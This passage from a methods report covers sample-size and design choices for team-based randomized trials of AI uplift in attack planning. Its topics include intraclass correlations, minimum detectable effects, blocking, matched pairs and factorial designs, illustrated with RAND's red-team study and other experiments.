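The average of m unrelated people would have a variance of T/m, so the part in square brackets is the design effect.

Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent participants who would provide the same precision. With an ICC of 0.3, the 36 people in one arm of the running example count as 36/1.6, or about 22.

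Doubling the number of people in the arm helps much more if the added people form new teams than if they join existing ones.

| One arm | People | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 teams of three | 36 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 12 teams of six | 72 | 2.5 | 29 |
| 24 teams of three | 72 | 1.6 | 45 |

At this ICC, 12 teams can never count as more than 40 people (12/0.3), however large they are. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that shows why. To detect a difference of Δ, each arm needs this many teams:

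2 × (z for significance + z for power)² × (between-team variance + within-team variance / team size) / Δ²

Adding members to each team reduces only the within-team part of the variance. Changing the team size would also change the estimand, because a six-person team may use AI differently from a three-person team.

### Guessing the ICC in advance

Researchers have to assume an ICC before the study starts, and published values for small groups vary widely. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU*, a study of hospital teams, found values from almost 0 to 0.06. *Team Emotional Intelligence* found 0.14 to 0.23 for cohesion in work teams. In *The Moderating Role of Team Conflict on Teams of Nursing Students*, the values were 0.41 for trust, 0.49 for conflict and 0.68 for creativity. According to figures cited in *Teams in Transition*, about half of the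 ICCs from earlier team research were 0.20 or lower, and another 16% were between 0.31 and 0.40.

Most of these values come from questionnaires about the team itself. Teammates' ratings of cohesion agree partly because they describe the same team. Scores on separate tests don't have that source of agreement, so the values may be too high for a test. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* (Bhat and Beretvas, 2026) cites a range of 0.045 to 0.271 for educational research, which may be a better guide to test scores.

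The ICC probably also changes during the exercise. Teammates assigned at random start out no more alike than strangers, and they may start out less alike if each team gets one strategist and one biologist, as RAND suggested. Schnaubert and Bodemer (2018) point out that people who learn together influence each other, which can make members of a group more similar and groups more different from each other. A test on the first day would therefore be a poor guide to the ICC after six weeks.

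A small pilot wouldn't help much either. Bhat and Beretvas list several formulas for the uncertainty of an ICC estimate. One of them, by the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives this standard error for k teams of m people:

(1 − ICC) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC] × √(2 / (m(m − 1)(k − 1)))

With 12 teams of three and an estimated ICC of 0.3, the standard error of the ICC estimate is about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to nearly 0.7, so the 36 people could be equivalent to anywhere from 15 to 36 independent participants. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 43 teams, which is more than the main study has.

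Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues faced this problem when planning a stroke care trial, as they describe in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* (2023). An earlier feasibility study had 413 patients but only 12 clusters, and its ICC estimate of 0.00 was too imprecise to use. They combined 34 estimates from 16 published trials, giving more weight to those that eight reviewers considered relevant. This gave a sample size of 450 to 480 patients, compared with 500 to 600 from the usual approach. Uplift researchers could do something similar if earlier studies published their ICCs, a practice that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends.

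A wrong guess at the ICC matters less when teams are small. With ICCs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the 72 participants in the running example would count as 60, 45 and 36 people. The design effect rises much faster with the ICC in larger groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with groups of 20, in which an ICC of only 0.05 produces a design effect of 1.95. Three-person teams would need an ICC of 0.475 to reach the same design effect.

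### The smallest effect a study can detect

A plan score doesn't vary within a team, so researchers don't need an ICC for it. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Aggregation in Team Research* that a multilevel model would have no within-team variance to separate from the between-team variance, although reviewers sometimes insist on one.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a stated chance, here 80%, of finding significant. For two equal arms with one score per team, it is approximately:

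(t for significance + t for power) × √(2 / teams per arm)

With 12 teams per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2/12), or 0.41 between-team standard deviations. An estimate has to be at least 2.07 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level. A true effect of exactly that size would produce a significant estimate only about half the time. To raise the chance to 80%, the true effect has to be 0.86 standard errors larger, or 2.93 in total. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.93 × 0.41, or 1.2 standard deviations.

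| Teams per arm | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | In the running example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Formulas for large samples use 1.96 and 0.84 in place of the t-values, so they overstate the power of small studies. With four teams per arm, they would give a smallest detectable effect of 2.0 standard deviations instead of 2.4. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding clusters to each arm to correct for this, or finding the power by simulation.

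RAND had four teams without AI and eight with it, so the square root becomes √(1/4 + 1/8), or 0.61. The minimum detectable effect was about 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.7 points. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, so the AI teams would have had to average about 5.2 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the 12 main plans scored that high. The published test implies a lower minimum, about 1.4 points, because the four internet-only scores happened to be close together, but four scores are too few to estimate reliably how much such teams vary.

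The uneven split made little difference. A two-to-one split needs 12.5% more units than an even one, according to a formula in *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials*. With six teams in each arm, the minimum detectable effect would still have been 1.6 points.

With 12 teams per arm, the running example can detect an effect of about 1.1 points, which is enough for some comparisons but not others. In the invented figures used earlier, a new model without safeguards raised scores by 1.4 points over the web alone and by 0.7 over AI that was already public. The study would detect the 1.4-point effect about 95% of the time but the 0.7-point effect less than half the time.

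A study this small is also likely to exaggerate any effect it finds. An estimate has to reach about 0.76 points to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 50% too large.

These calculations assume a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is close to the figure for RAND's 12 main teams. But scores from 12 teams are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the running example's minimum detectable effect could be as low as 0.7 points or as high as 1.9. Blocking on something that predicts scores could lower the minimum detectable effect, as could having each team plan both with and without AI.

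Teams that break up can raise the standard deviation considerably. If one team in each arm of the running example broke up and scored 1 while the others averaged about 4, the standard deviation would rise from 0.9 to about 1.2, and the minimum detectable effect from 1.1 to 1.4 points. Keeping one struggling team together in each arm could improve the study's ability to detect an effect as much as recruiting more than a dozen new teams.

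### What the 2026 guidelines would require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter standard. For new claims about what AI causes, it calls for a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Where a field has no benchmarks for effect size, it recommends planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

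The table shows how many teams per arm a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting effects of different sizes.

| True effect (standard deviations) | In the running example (points) | Teams per arm, p < 0.05 | Teams per arm, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 12 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 26 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 64 | 109 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 100 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 176 | 298 |

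To meet both recommendations, a study with three-person teams would need 338 teams (1,014 people) for an effect of 0.4, or 596 teams (1,788 people) for an effect of 0.3. If each team worked for six weeks, the larger study would take more than 200 person-years. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had more than 1,000 participants. The median sample of 110 people would make 18 teams per arm, enough to detect an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations at the stricter threshold. This is three or four times the effect the guidelines recommend planning for.

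So many teams are needed mainly because the target effect is small. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 increases the number of teams by about 70%, while reducing the target effect from 1.2 to 0.4 standard deviations multiplies it by eight.

The guidelines give good reasons for a strict threshold: early studies set precedents for a field, researchers can analyze the same data in many ways, and the results feed into decisions about releasing models. They also cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences replicate, with effects typically less than half the original size. A study of 24 teams is especially vulnerable to both problems because only large estimates reach significance.

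But a strict threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. With 24 teams and a true effect of 1.1 points, it lowers the chance of a significant result from 80% to about 45%. In research on attack planning, missing real uplift could be worse than raising a false alarm. The guidelines recommend treating p-values as a scale of evidence and describing results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". If a team study found a 1.1-point effect with a p-value of 0.02, the researchers could report it as suggestive, and a company could reasonably take precautions without waiting for a p-value of 0.005.

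The target effect is harder to judge. The 0.3 to 0.4 in the guidelines is only a default, and they also recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations is 0.36 points in the running example. On RAND's scale, a full point separates a plan with "multiple flaws" from one with "several modest flaws", so about a third of a point looks unimportant. It could matter more if the concern is the few best plans. With a comparison average of 4 and a danger line of 6, adding 0.36 points to every score would raise the share of teams above the line from 1.3% to 3.4%. However, a 24-team study has little chance of detecting such a shift, and its researchers should say so before they start.

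The number of teams matters just as much when a company wants to show that a model adds little. For this purpose, the guidelines suggest equivalence testing, which tests whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Even if the true effect were zero, a study would need about 41 teams per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of half a point, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. With 12 teams per arm, it could rule out only an uplift of about 0.95 points or more.

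Researchers could reach larger numbers by combining studies. Five 24-team studies with the same task, comparison and scoring would together have 60 teams per arm and could detect an effect of about half a standard deviation at the 0.05 level. But each study would probably test a newer model than the last, so the combined estimate would not apply to any single system.

The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet piloted them or shown that following them improves research. For a six-week team exercise, such rules are less useful than choosing a target effect that suits the decision at hand and publishing the minimum detectable effect with the result.

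### More teams or longer exercises

Researchers can also run more teams if each one works for less time. Suppose members work up to 80 hours each, as in RAND's study, and each team takes another 30 hours of staff time for recruitment, training and judging. The 24 teams in the running example would use up to 6,480 person-hours. The table shows what the same total would allow with shorter exercises, assuming scores vary just as much between teams.

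| Hours per member | Hours per team, including staff time | Number of teams | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 270 | 24 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 150 | 43 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 90 | 72 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 60 | 108 | 0.5 |

Halving the working time does not quite double the number of teams, because the staff time per team stays the same. It lowers the minimum detectable effect by about a quarter. Shortening the exercise is therefore worthwhile if AI's effect in the shorter exercise is at least three-quarters of its effect in the longer one.

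AI access could easily have a larger or smaller effect in a multi-week exercise than in a short one. Teams may need several weeks to learn what a model is good at and to catch its errors, in which case a short exercise would understate its value. Or the AI may mainly help teams reach a decent draft quickly, and teams without it may catch up by week six. A short exercise would then overstate what AI adds to the finished plan.

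Evidence from other kinds of team suggests that very short exercises are a poor substitute for long ones. *There Is Light and There Is Darkness* measured the performance of business teams at five points in time. Performance at the first point correlated only 0.21 with performance at the last, but the correlation rose to 0.79 by the third point and 0.91 by the fourth. These figures show how early the stronger teams begin to outperform the others, and the effect of AI may develop at a different pace. But if planning teams develop in a similar way, cutting a six-week exercise to four weeks would lose much less information about final performance than cutting it to one. At the same weekly workload, a four-week exercise would leave room for 34 teams and reduce the minimum detectable effect to about 1.0 standard deviation, or 0.9 points.

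## Forming the teams and assigning them to arms

Adding teams makes a study more precise, but it is expensive. Researchers can gain some of the same precision before the exercise begins by giving each arm a similar mix of strong and weak teams. To do this fairly, they have to assess each team's strength before anyone knows which teams will have AI.

### The order of the steps

In the running example, the steps could go like this.

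| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recruit | 72 people, plus a few reserves, agree to take part in either arm |
| Measure | Everyone takes a short test of relevant skills and reports their experience with AI |
| Form teams | Researchers put the 72 people into 24 teams |
| Team task | Each team writes a short practice plan without AI, and judges score it |
| Block | Researchers sort the teams into similar sets |
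| Randomize | Someone outside the study draws the arms by lot |
| Reveal | Teams and staff learn the result on the first day |

The draw comes late because knowing the result could change any of the earlier steps. Organizers who know a team will have AI may give it the recruit who is best with chatbots. People who learn they are in the comparison arm may lose interest and quit before they start. Knowing the result can also distort baseline scores. In *Rejoinder* (2009), a reply to commentators on their work, the statisticians Imai, King and Nall warn that a survey taken just before a program starts may pick up people's reactions to the prospect of being in the control group.

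*Enhancing LPG adoption in Ghana (ELAG)*, a trial to promote cooking gas, safeguarded the assignment by having an independent epidemiologist make the final draw and by keeping the result from field staff until they had finished collecting the baseline data.

### Existing teams or new ones

Researchers can recruit groups that already work together, such as colleagues from one lab, or build teams from individuals. Members of an existing group know who checks whose work and who tends to miss deadlines, so they probably behave more like a real attacking group than three strangers would. But existing groups can differ widely in skill, and it may be hard to find 24 suitable and willing ones.

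Teams of strangers are easier to balance than established teams, but they spend part of the exercise learning to work together. AI might also help them more, because they don't yet know what they can get from each other. The true effect of AI access may therefore differ between the two kinds of team, so choosing between them is partly a choice of estimand.

A middle course is to fix the roles on each team and fill each role at random from people qualified for it. RAND suggested teams of a strategist, a biologist and someone who knew language models. With 24 recruits for each role, researchers could form 24 teams by randomly drawing one person per role. The language model specialist has less to contribute in the comparison arm, but the comparison is still fair because teams in both arms have one.

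Fixed roles can make teams much more alike. Suppose skill is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 among the recruits. If researchers form teams of three at random, the teams' average skill has a standard deviation of about 0.58. If they instead draw one member from the top third of recruits, one from the middle and one from the bottom, the standard deviation falls to about 0.26. But this even mixing produces few very strong teams, which is a drawback if the concern is the best plans.

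For a study of 24 teams, fixed roles filled at random are probably the best choice, unless the concern is specifically about established groups.

### Where the noise comes from

Plan scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.9, or a variance of 0.81. If four judges score each plan, their errors make up about a fifth of that variance. Among RAND's 12 main teams, differences between scenarios account for roughly a third of the variance within arms. If the running example is similar, a little under half of its variance comes from differences between teams in what their members know, how hard they work and how well they cooperate. These shares are rough because 12 scores are too few to estimate them precisely, but the teams are probably the largest source of noise.

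Qualifications only partly predict these differences. RAND recruited one of its extra teams for its skill with language models, and that team wrote the highest-scoring plan. But after reading its chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues concluded that this skill had not influenced the result. They credited the plan's biology score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature. A practice task might have revealed that diligence, but a questionnaire about AI experience would not have.

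### What a short team task is worth

Let r be the correlation between a team's practice task score and its final plan score. A straight line that predicts final scores from practice scores accounts for r² of the variance in final scores. Researchers can subtract each team's predicted score from its final score and compare the arms on the differences, which have variance (1 − r²) × 0.81.

For example, suppose both scores have the same standard deviation and their correlation, r, is 0.5, so each extra practice point predicts half a point on the final plan. If the AI teams were ahead by 0.4 points on the practice task, they would probably have finished 0.2 points ahead without AI. The adjustment removes those 0.2 points from the estimated effect.

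The table shows what this does for 24 teams, assuming that the arms start out balanced on the practice score.

| Practice task | Variance removed | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Worth as many teams as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.37 | 1.08 | 24 |
| r = 0.5 | 25% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 32 |
| r = 0.7 | 49% | 0.26 | 0.77 | 47 |

At r = 0.7, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.7 points rises from less than half to about 72%.

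A one-day task takes 24 person-hours per team, or 576 in total. The main exercise takes 270 person-hours per team, so the same time would staff about two more teams. The task is therefore the better use of that time if r is above about 0.3, or slightly higher once the judges' time is included.

Noisy judging limits how high r can go. If one judge with a reliability of 0.5 scores the practice plans, and four judges score the final plans with a combined reliability of 0.8, r cannot exceed √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63, even if the teams' true quality never changes. If four judges score both sets of plans, the limit rises to 0.8.

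### Whether strong teams stay strong

A practice task helps only if teams that do well on one task also do well on another. Woolley and colleagues argued that this is the case in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, negotiations and brainstorming, and found a general factor in the groups' scores. They called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with general intelligence in individuals.

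According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, this factor accounted for 43–44% of the variance in performance across tasks. Its correlation with how groups did on a separate task was 0.52 for computer checkers but only 0.28 for architectural design. Writing a plan is presumably more like the design task.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined this work and argued that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Later research has been less encouraging than the original result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled data from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). *High-performing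 teams* cites a review that found that the factor applied only to well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, while performance on tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity had several separate dimensions.

A correlation of 0.26 removes only 7% of the variance, which improves precision less than adding two teams would, so a day of puzzles would not be worth the time. The practice task should be a small version of the real one, such as a plan for a harmless project, scored by the same judges on the same scale. Even then, a correlation of 0.7 looks optimistic, because the first and last measurements of performance correlated only 0.21 among the business teams mentioned earlier. Researchers should choose the number of teams as if r were about 0.3. Any higher correlation would give them extra precision.

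### Blocking by scenario and skill

If researchers randomize 24 teams without blocking, the arms' average practice scores will differ by more than 0.4 standard deviations about a third of the time. Adjustment corrects for this difference afterwards, but blocking prevents most of it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends dividing units into ever smaller blocks until each has two treated and two control units. In the running example, that would mean ranking the teams by practice score and dividing them into six blocks of four.

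Blocking on a useless variable does little harm. The same paper proves that, on average over repeated samples from a large population, blocking with equal shares in each arm can't make the estimate less precise. The only drawback is a less certain estimate of the noise, which slightly lowers the power of the test.

Scenarios are easier to balance than skill because researchers can choose which team gets which scenario. Four scenarios and two arms make eight combinations, so researchers could rank the 24 teams by practice score, cut the list into three bands of eight, and randomly give each team in a band a different combination. Every scenario would then have three teams with AI and three without, and every band would have four teams in each arm. Three bands account for about four-fifths of the variance in a normally distributed practice score, and adjusting for the score itself accounts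 for most of the rest.

### Matching teams in pairs

The smallest block is a pair, with one team in each arm. *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) proves that the most precise way to block is to rank units by their predicted outcome and pair neighbors. *A Cluster Randomised Controlled Trial of a Pharmacist-Led Collaborative Intervention* used a similar method with 31 medical practices. The researchers ranked the practices by how many patients had met their cholesterol target, paired neighbors and drew one from each pair at random. Because the number of practices was odd, one set had three.

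Pairing can make an estimate much more precise. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes an experiment with eight pairs of classrooms, in which one class in each pair watched an educational television program. The estimated effect was 13.4 points, with a standard error of 4.6 when the calculation used the pairs and 7.8 when it ignored them.

The disadvantage of pairing is that 12 pairs provide only 12 differences from which to estimate the noise. An estimate then has to be 2.20 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 2.07 for 24 unpaired teams. With three pairs, the threshold is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for six unpaired teams. For this reason, Martin and colleagues (1993) warned that matching would probably reduce power with fewer than about 10 pairs.

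Imai, King and Nall (2009), in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, argued that researchers should pair clusters whenever feasible, even with as few as three pairs. With three pairs, the outcomes within pairs must have a correlation of at least 0.56 for matching to be worthwhile. In their data from a Mexican health insurance program, more than 85% of the 67 outcomes met this threshold.

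That argument doesn't carry over well to teams of three. It depends on clusters of unequal size, because matching on size raises the correlations when each cluster is weighted by its population. When Imai and colleagues weighted the clusters equally, the median correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.20, and only 4% of the outcomes passed. Planning teams are all the same size, so the older caution is the better guide for a study with only a few pairs.

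With the 12 pairs in the running example, a correlation of only about 0.1 within pairs is enough for pairing to help. Two teams with the same practice score have final scores that correlate by r², which is 0.25 if r is 0.5. Pairing would therefore help, but not much more than blocks of four, which make the analysis easier. Pairs also make missing scores harder to handle, because the analyst usually has to drop the missing team's partner too, although this doesn't arise if a team that breaks up scores 1.

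### Discarding unbalanced draws

Researchers can also list the possible assignments, remove those that leave the arms too different, and draw one of the rest at random. Statisticians call this covariate-constrained randomization. There are 2,704,156 ways to split 24 teams into two arms of 12, so keeping only the best-balanced tenth would still leave about 270,000 to draw from.

In *Mind the gap*, Kristunas, Grayling and colleagues (2022) simulated trials with 10 to 26 clusters and found that restricting the random draw to well-balanced assignments gave up to 20 percentage points more power than the worst-balanced assignments. Earlier simulations had found only a small gain over an average unrestricted draw when both were analyzed with the same adjustment. Restriction therefore mainly protects against an unlucky draw that leaves the arms badly balanced. The analysis must adjust for every variable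 used in the restriction, or the false-positive rate will be wrong.

A balance rule that is too strict can leave very little to chance. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials* (Ivers, Halperin and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with four clusters whose baseline scores are 25, 50, 60 and 75. They can be split evenly into two arms in six ways. If researchers accept only splits in which the arm averages differ by less than 10, two remain, and both put the highest and lowest clusters together. With 24 teams split evenly, any two teams should land in the same arm in about 48% of the acceptable draws. If some pair lands together in nearly all of those draws or almost none, the rule is too strict.

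Researchers should also fix the assignment rule before they draw. If they redraw because they dislike an assignment, nobody can work out afterwards which assignments were possible, and calculating an exact p-value requires knowing that.

Ivers and colleagues consider covariate-constrained randomization, which discards unbalanced draws, generally the best choice for cluster trials. They find that matching has the fewest advantages of the alternatives to a simple draw. For 24 teams with one good practice score, the three-band design is simpler than constrained randomization and probably does nearly as well. Constrained randomization is more useful when researchers need to balance several measures at once.

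### When the assignment goes wrong

The most serious failure is to form or change teams after someone knows the assignment. Signs of this include a team list dated after the draw and more withdrawals from one arm than the other before the first day. A large gap in practice scores between the arms is also suspicious, because without blocking, a fair draw of 12 teams per arm produces a gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations only about one time in 20. Adjusting for the practice score can't fully correct this, because the arms may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

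One exceptional recruit can also skew the comparison between arms, even after a fair draw. Someone who adds 3 points to their team's plan raises the average of a 12-team arm by a quarter of a point, and that of a four-team arm, like RAND's internet-only arm, by three-quarters of a point. Analysts can look for this problem by checking whether the estimate changes sharply when they leave out one team. If one team does far better than every other on the practice task, researchers can exclude it before the draw, provided they report doing so. If they excluded it afterwards, readers might suspect them of choosing their result.

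Finally, researchers may block on too many variables. With 24 teams, four scenarios, two skill levels and two levels of AI experience make 16 blocks, averaging one and a half teams each. A block with one team does not help balance the arms, and several blocks with odd numbers of teams can leave the arms unequal in size. Kristunas and colleagues describe a planned trial of ten emergency departments in which three yes-or-no characteristics made eight possible blocks, only two of which had more than one department. Ivers and colleagues report that blocking stops working as the number of blocks approaches half the number of units, and that some statisticians recommend staying below a quarter, which means fewer than six blocks for 24 teams. Researchers can instead adjust for extra variables in the analysis, but in simulations by Kristunas and colleagues, adjusting for weak predictors lowered power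 by up to 20 percentage points.

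## Testing AI access together with a second factor

Blocking gives each arm a similar mix of teams, but comparing the arms still shows only the average effect of AI. Researchers may also want to know whether AI helps some teams more than others, such as those trained to use it. A factorial design can address this by randomly assigning teams to combinations of two or more factors, such as AI access and training.

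Suppose the second factor in the running example is a day of training in using AI for research. Each team now has four potential scores instead of two, one for each combination of AI access and training. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) develops this extension of the potential outcomes framework. The table gives invented average scores for six teams in each combination.

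| | No AI | AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Training | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The main effect of AI is the average of its effects with and without training:

main effect = [(both − training only) + (AI only − neither)] / 2 = (1.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.9

The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

interaction = (both − training only) − (AI only − neither) = 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0

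The interaction is the same if we start from training, which adds 1.0 points to teams with AI and nothing to teams without it. The main effect of training is the average of the two, 0.5 points.

### Factors to randomize and traits to block on

Researchers can randomly assign training, but not ten years of laboratory experience. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, distinguishes factors that define the randomized treatments from factors that describe the units, which here are teams. Researchers can block teams on a factor of the second kind, such as experience, and randomize AI access within each block. This gives a fair estimate of AI's effect among experienced teams and another among inexperienced teams. If the two effects differ, experience may not be the reason, because experienced teams may also be older or more diligent.

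The same problem affects comparisons between weapon domains. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one of four domains, with 35 to 49 participants per access group in each domain. They had assigned people to domains according to what each person had studied, and the scenarios and many of the judges also differed. The model may have helped more in that domain because of the subject matter, the participants or the scoring.

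When researchers form the teams, they can randomize which ones get an expert. With 12 biologists available, they could draw lots for which 12 of the 24 teams get one and give the other teams a generalist. This would measure the effect of having a biologist instead of a generalist, including the effects of any other differences between the two kinds of recruit. RAND's extra teams can't provide such an estimate because the researchers recruited them separately.

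A study that tests AI access together with safeguards has three conditions: no AI, AI with safeguards, and AI without them. There is no fourth condition, as there would be in a 2×2 design, because a team without AI has no safeguards to switch off. A study of training could also use three conditions by leaving out the teams that learn to use AI but never get it. Each condition would then have eight teams instead of six, which lowers the standard error of a comparison between two conditions from 0.52 to 0.45 points. But researchers couldn't tell whether the training made the AI more useful or simply taught people to write better plans.

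In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich recommend leaving out the group that gets both treatments when researchers care mainly about each treatment on its own. In a misuse study, that would often be the wrong choice, because trained people with AI may be the most concerning group.

### What 24 teams can detect

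In a factorial design, researchers estimate the main effect of AI by comparing the 12 teams that have it with the 12 that don't, then regroup the same 24 teams to estimate the effect of training.

| Effect | Teams compared | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of AI | 12 with 12 | 0.37 | 1.2 standard deviations, or 1.1 points |
| Effect of AI among trained teams | 6 with 6 | 0.52 | 1.7 standard deviations, or 1.5 points |
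| Interaction | The difference between two 6-with-6 comparisons | 0.73 | 2.4 standard deviations, or 2.2 points |

The main effect is about as easy to detect as it would be in a parallel-arm study. The medical statistician Richard Peto described this in 1978 as "two independent answers for the price of one", according to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's examples is ISIS-2, which tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on the same 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The trial's researchers assumed that neither drug would change the effect of the other.

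That assumption is risky for AI and training, because the training is meant to make the AI more useful. But measuring the interaction takes many more teams. The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so the interaction has to be twice as large to be as easy to detect. An interaction that large would mean, for example, that AI adds 2.2 points to trained teams' scores and nothing to untrained teams' scores.

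The number of teams needed rises with the square of the precision required. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many teams as detecting the main effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. The 1.0-point interaction in the invented example would require about 100 teams. With 24 teams, the chance of detecting it is about 25%, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.5 points, which is 50% above the true value. Muralidharan and colleagues warn about this exaggeration and conclude that most experiments are too small to detect interactions.

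Dividing an interaction by two doesn't make it any easier to detect, because the effect shrinks along with its standard error. Some textbooks seem to suggest that factorial experiments measure interactions more precisely than they do. Ronald Fisher, who developed these experiments for agriculture, wrote that they measure interactions as precisely as the effects of single ingredients. This is true if the interaction is defined as his colleague Frank Yates defined it, with the division by two. Walwyn and colleagues explain that halving the interaction gives it the same standard error as a main effect. Halving also simplifies the arithmetic: in the example, the effect of AI is 0.9 − 0.5 without training and 0.9 + 0.5 with it.

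Larger studies have also based their sample sizes on main effects. Walwyn and colleagues describe a British program on blood transfusion practice in which each 2×2 trial randomized about 130 hospital trusts. The researchers thought an interaction was plausible and planned to estimate it, but they chose the number of trusts to detect main effects.

### When a main effect misleads

In the invented example, AI access adds 0.4 points for untrained teams and 1.4 for trained ones. The main effect of 0.9 points is the average for a population in which half the teams are trained, a proportion the researchers chose. If only one in ten real groups had such training, the average effect would be 0.5 points.

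AI access can also help some teams and hurt others. If it raised trained teams' scores by 0.8 points and lowered untrained teams' scores by 0.8, its main effect would be zero. A company that looked only at the main effect might conclude that the model was harmless.

With 24 teams, a test of the interaction is likely to be nonsignificant even when the interaction is large, so a nonsignificant result doesn't justify leaving the interaction out of the analysis. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals from 2007 to 2017 and found that 19 had left out the interactions. When they put the interactions back in, more than half of the results lost significance. Part of that loss reflects lower precision, so those findings weren't necessarily false, but their significance depended heavily on assuming that the interactions were zero.

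Researchers should therefore name their main comparison in advance and publish all four averages. If the decision concerns skilled users, they would do better to train every team and compare 12 teams that have AI access with 12 that don't. That design would detect the 1.4-point effect in the example about 95% of the time, compared with about 73% for the trained half of a factorial study. A factorial design makes more sense when researchers want to know the average over both levels, or when the study has far more than 24 teams.

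### Experiments that crossed two factors

A series of crisis wargames shows how much easier it is to establish a main effect than an interaction. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game 12 times, with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbor and wrote a response plan for each of two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned whether each team had a cyber exploit against the neighbor's nuclear command system, and crossed this with whether the team's own command system had a vulnerability.

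No team used nuclear weapons in the milder first scenario. The table shows the share that did in the second.

| | No vulnerability | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 0% | 0% |
| Exploit | 21% | 11% |

The exploit raised nuclear use by 21 percentage points without a vulnerability and by 11 points with one, so its main effect, the average of the two, was 16 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur well under 1% of the time. The interaction is much less certain, because the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to only about three teams.

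The conditions were also less distinct than they appear in the table. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues had also considered varying the balance of power between the two countries, but decided they had too few teams. A third factor with two levels would have left about 14 teams in each combination.

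The Procter & Gamble experiment crossed AI access with working alone or in a pair. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the paper on the experiment, analyzes 791 employees who spent one day developing product ideas. The sample comprised 154 individuals without AI, 155 individuals with AI, 115 pairs without AI and 126 pairs with AI. The researchers randomized people separately within each combination of business unit and region, and experts rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above individuals without AI.

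| | No AI | AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In a pair | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The main effect of AI is 0.26 standard deviations, which overstates the estimated gain for pairs and understates it for individuals. The estimate for pairs is more relevant to a study of teams, and it was 0.15 standard deviations and not significant (p = 0.24). A parallel-arm study would need more than 700 teams per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

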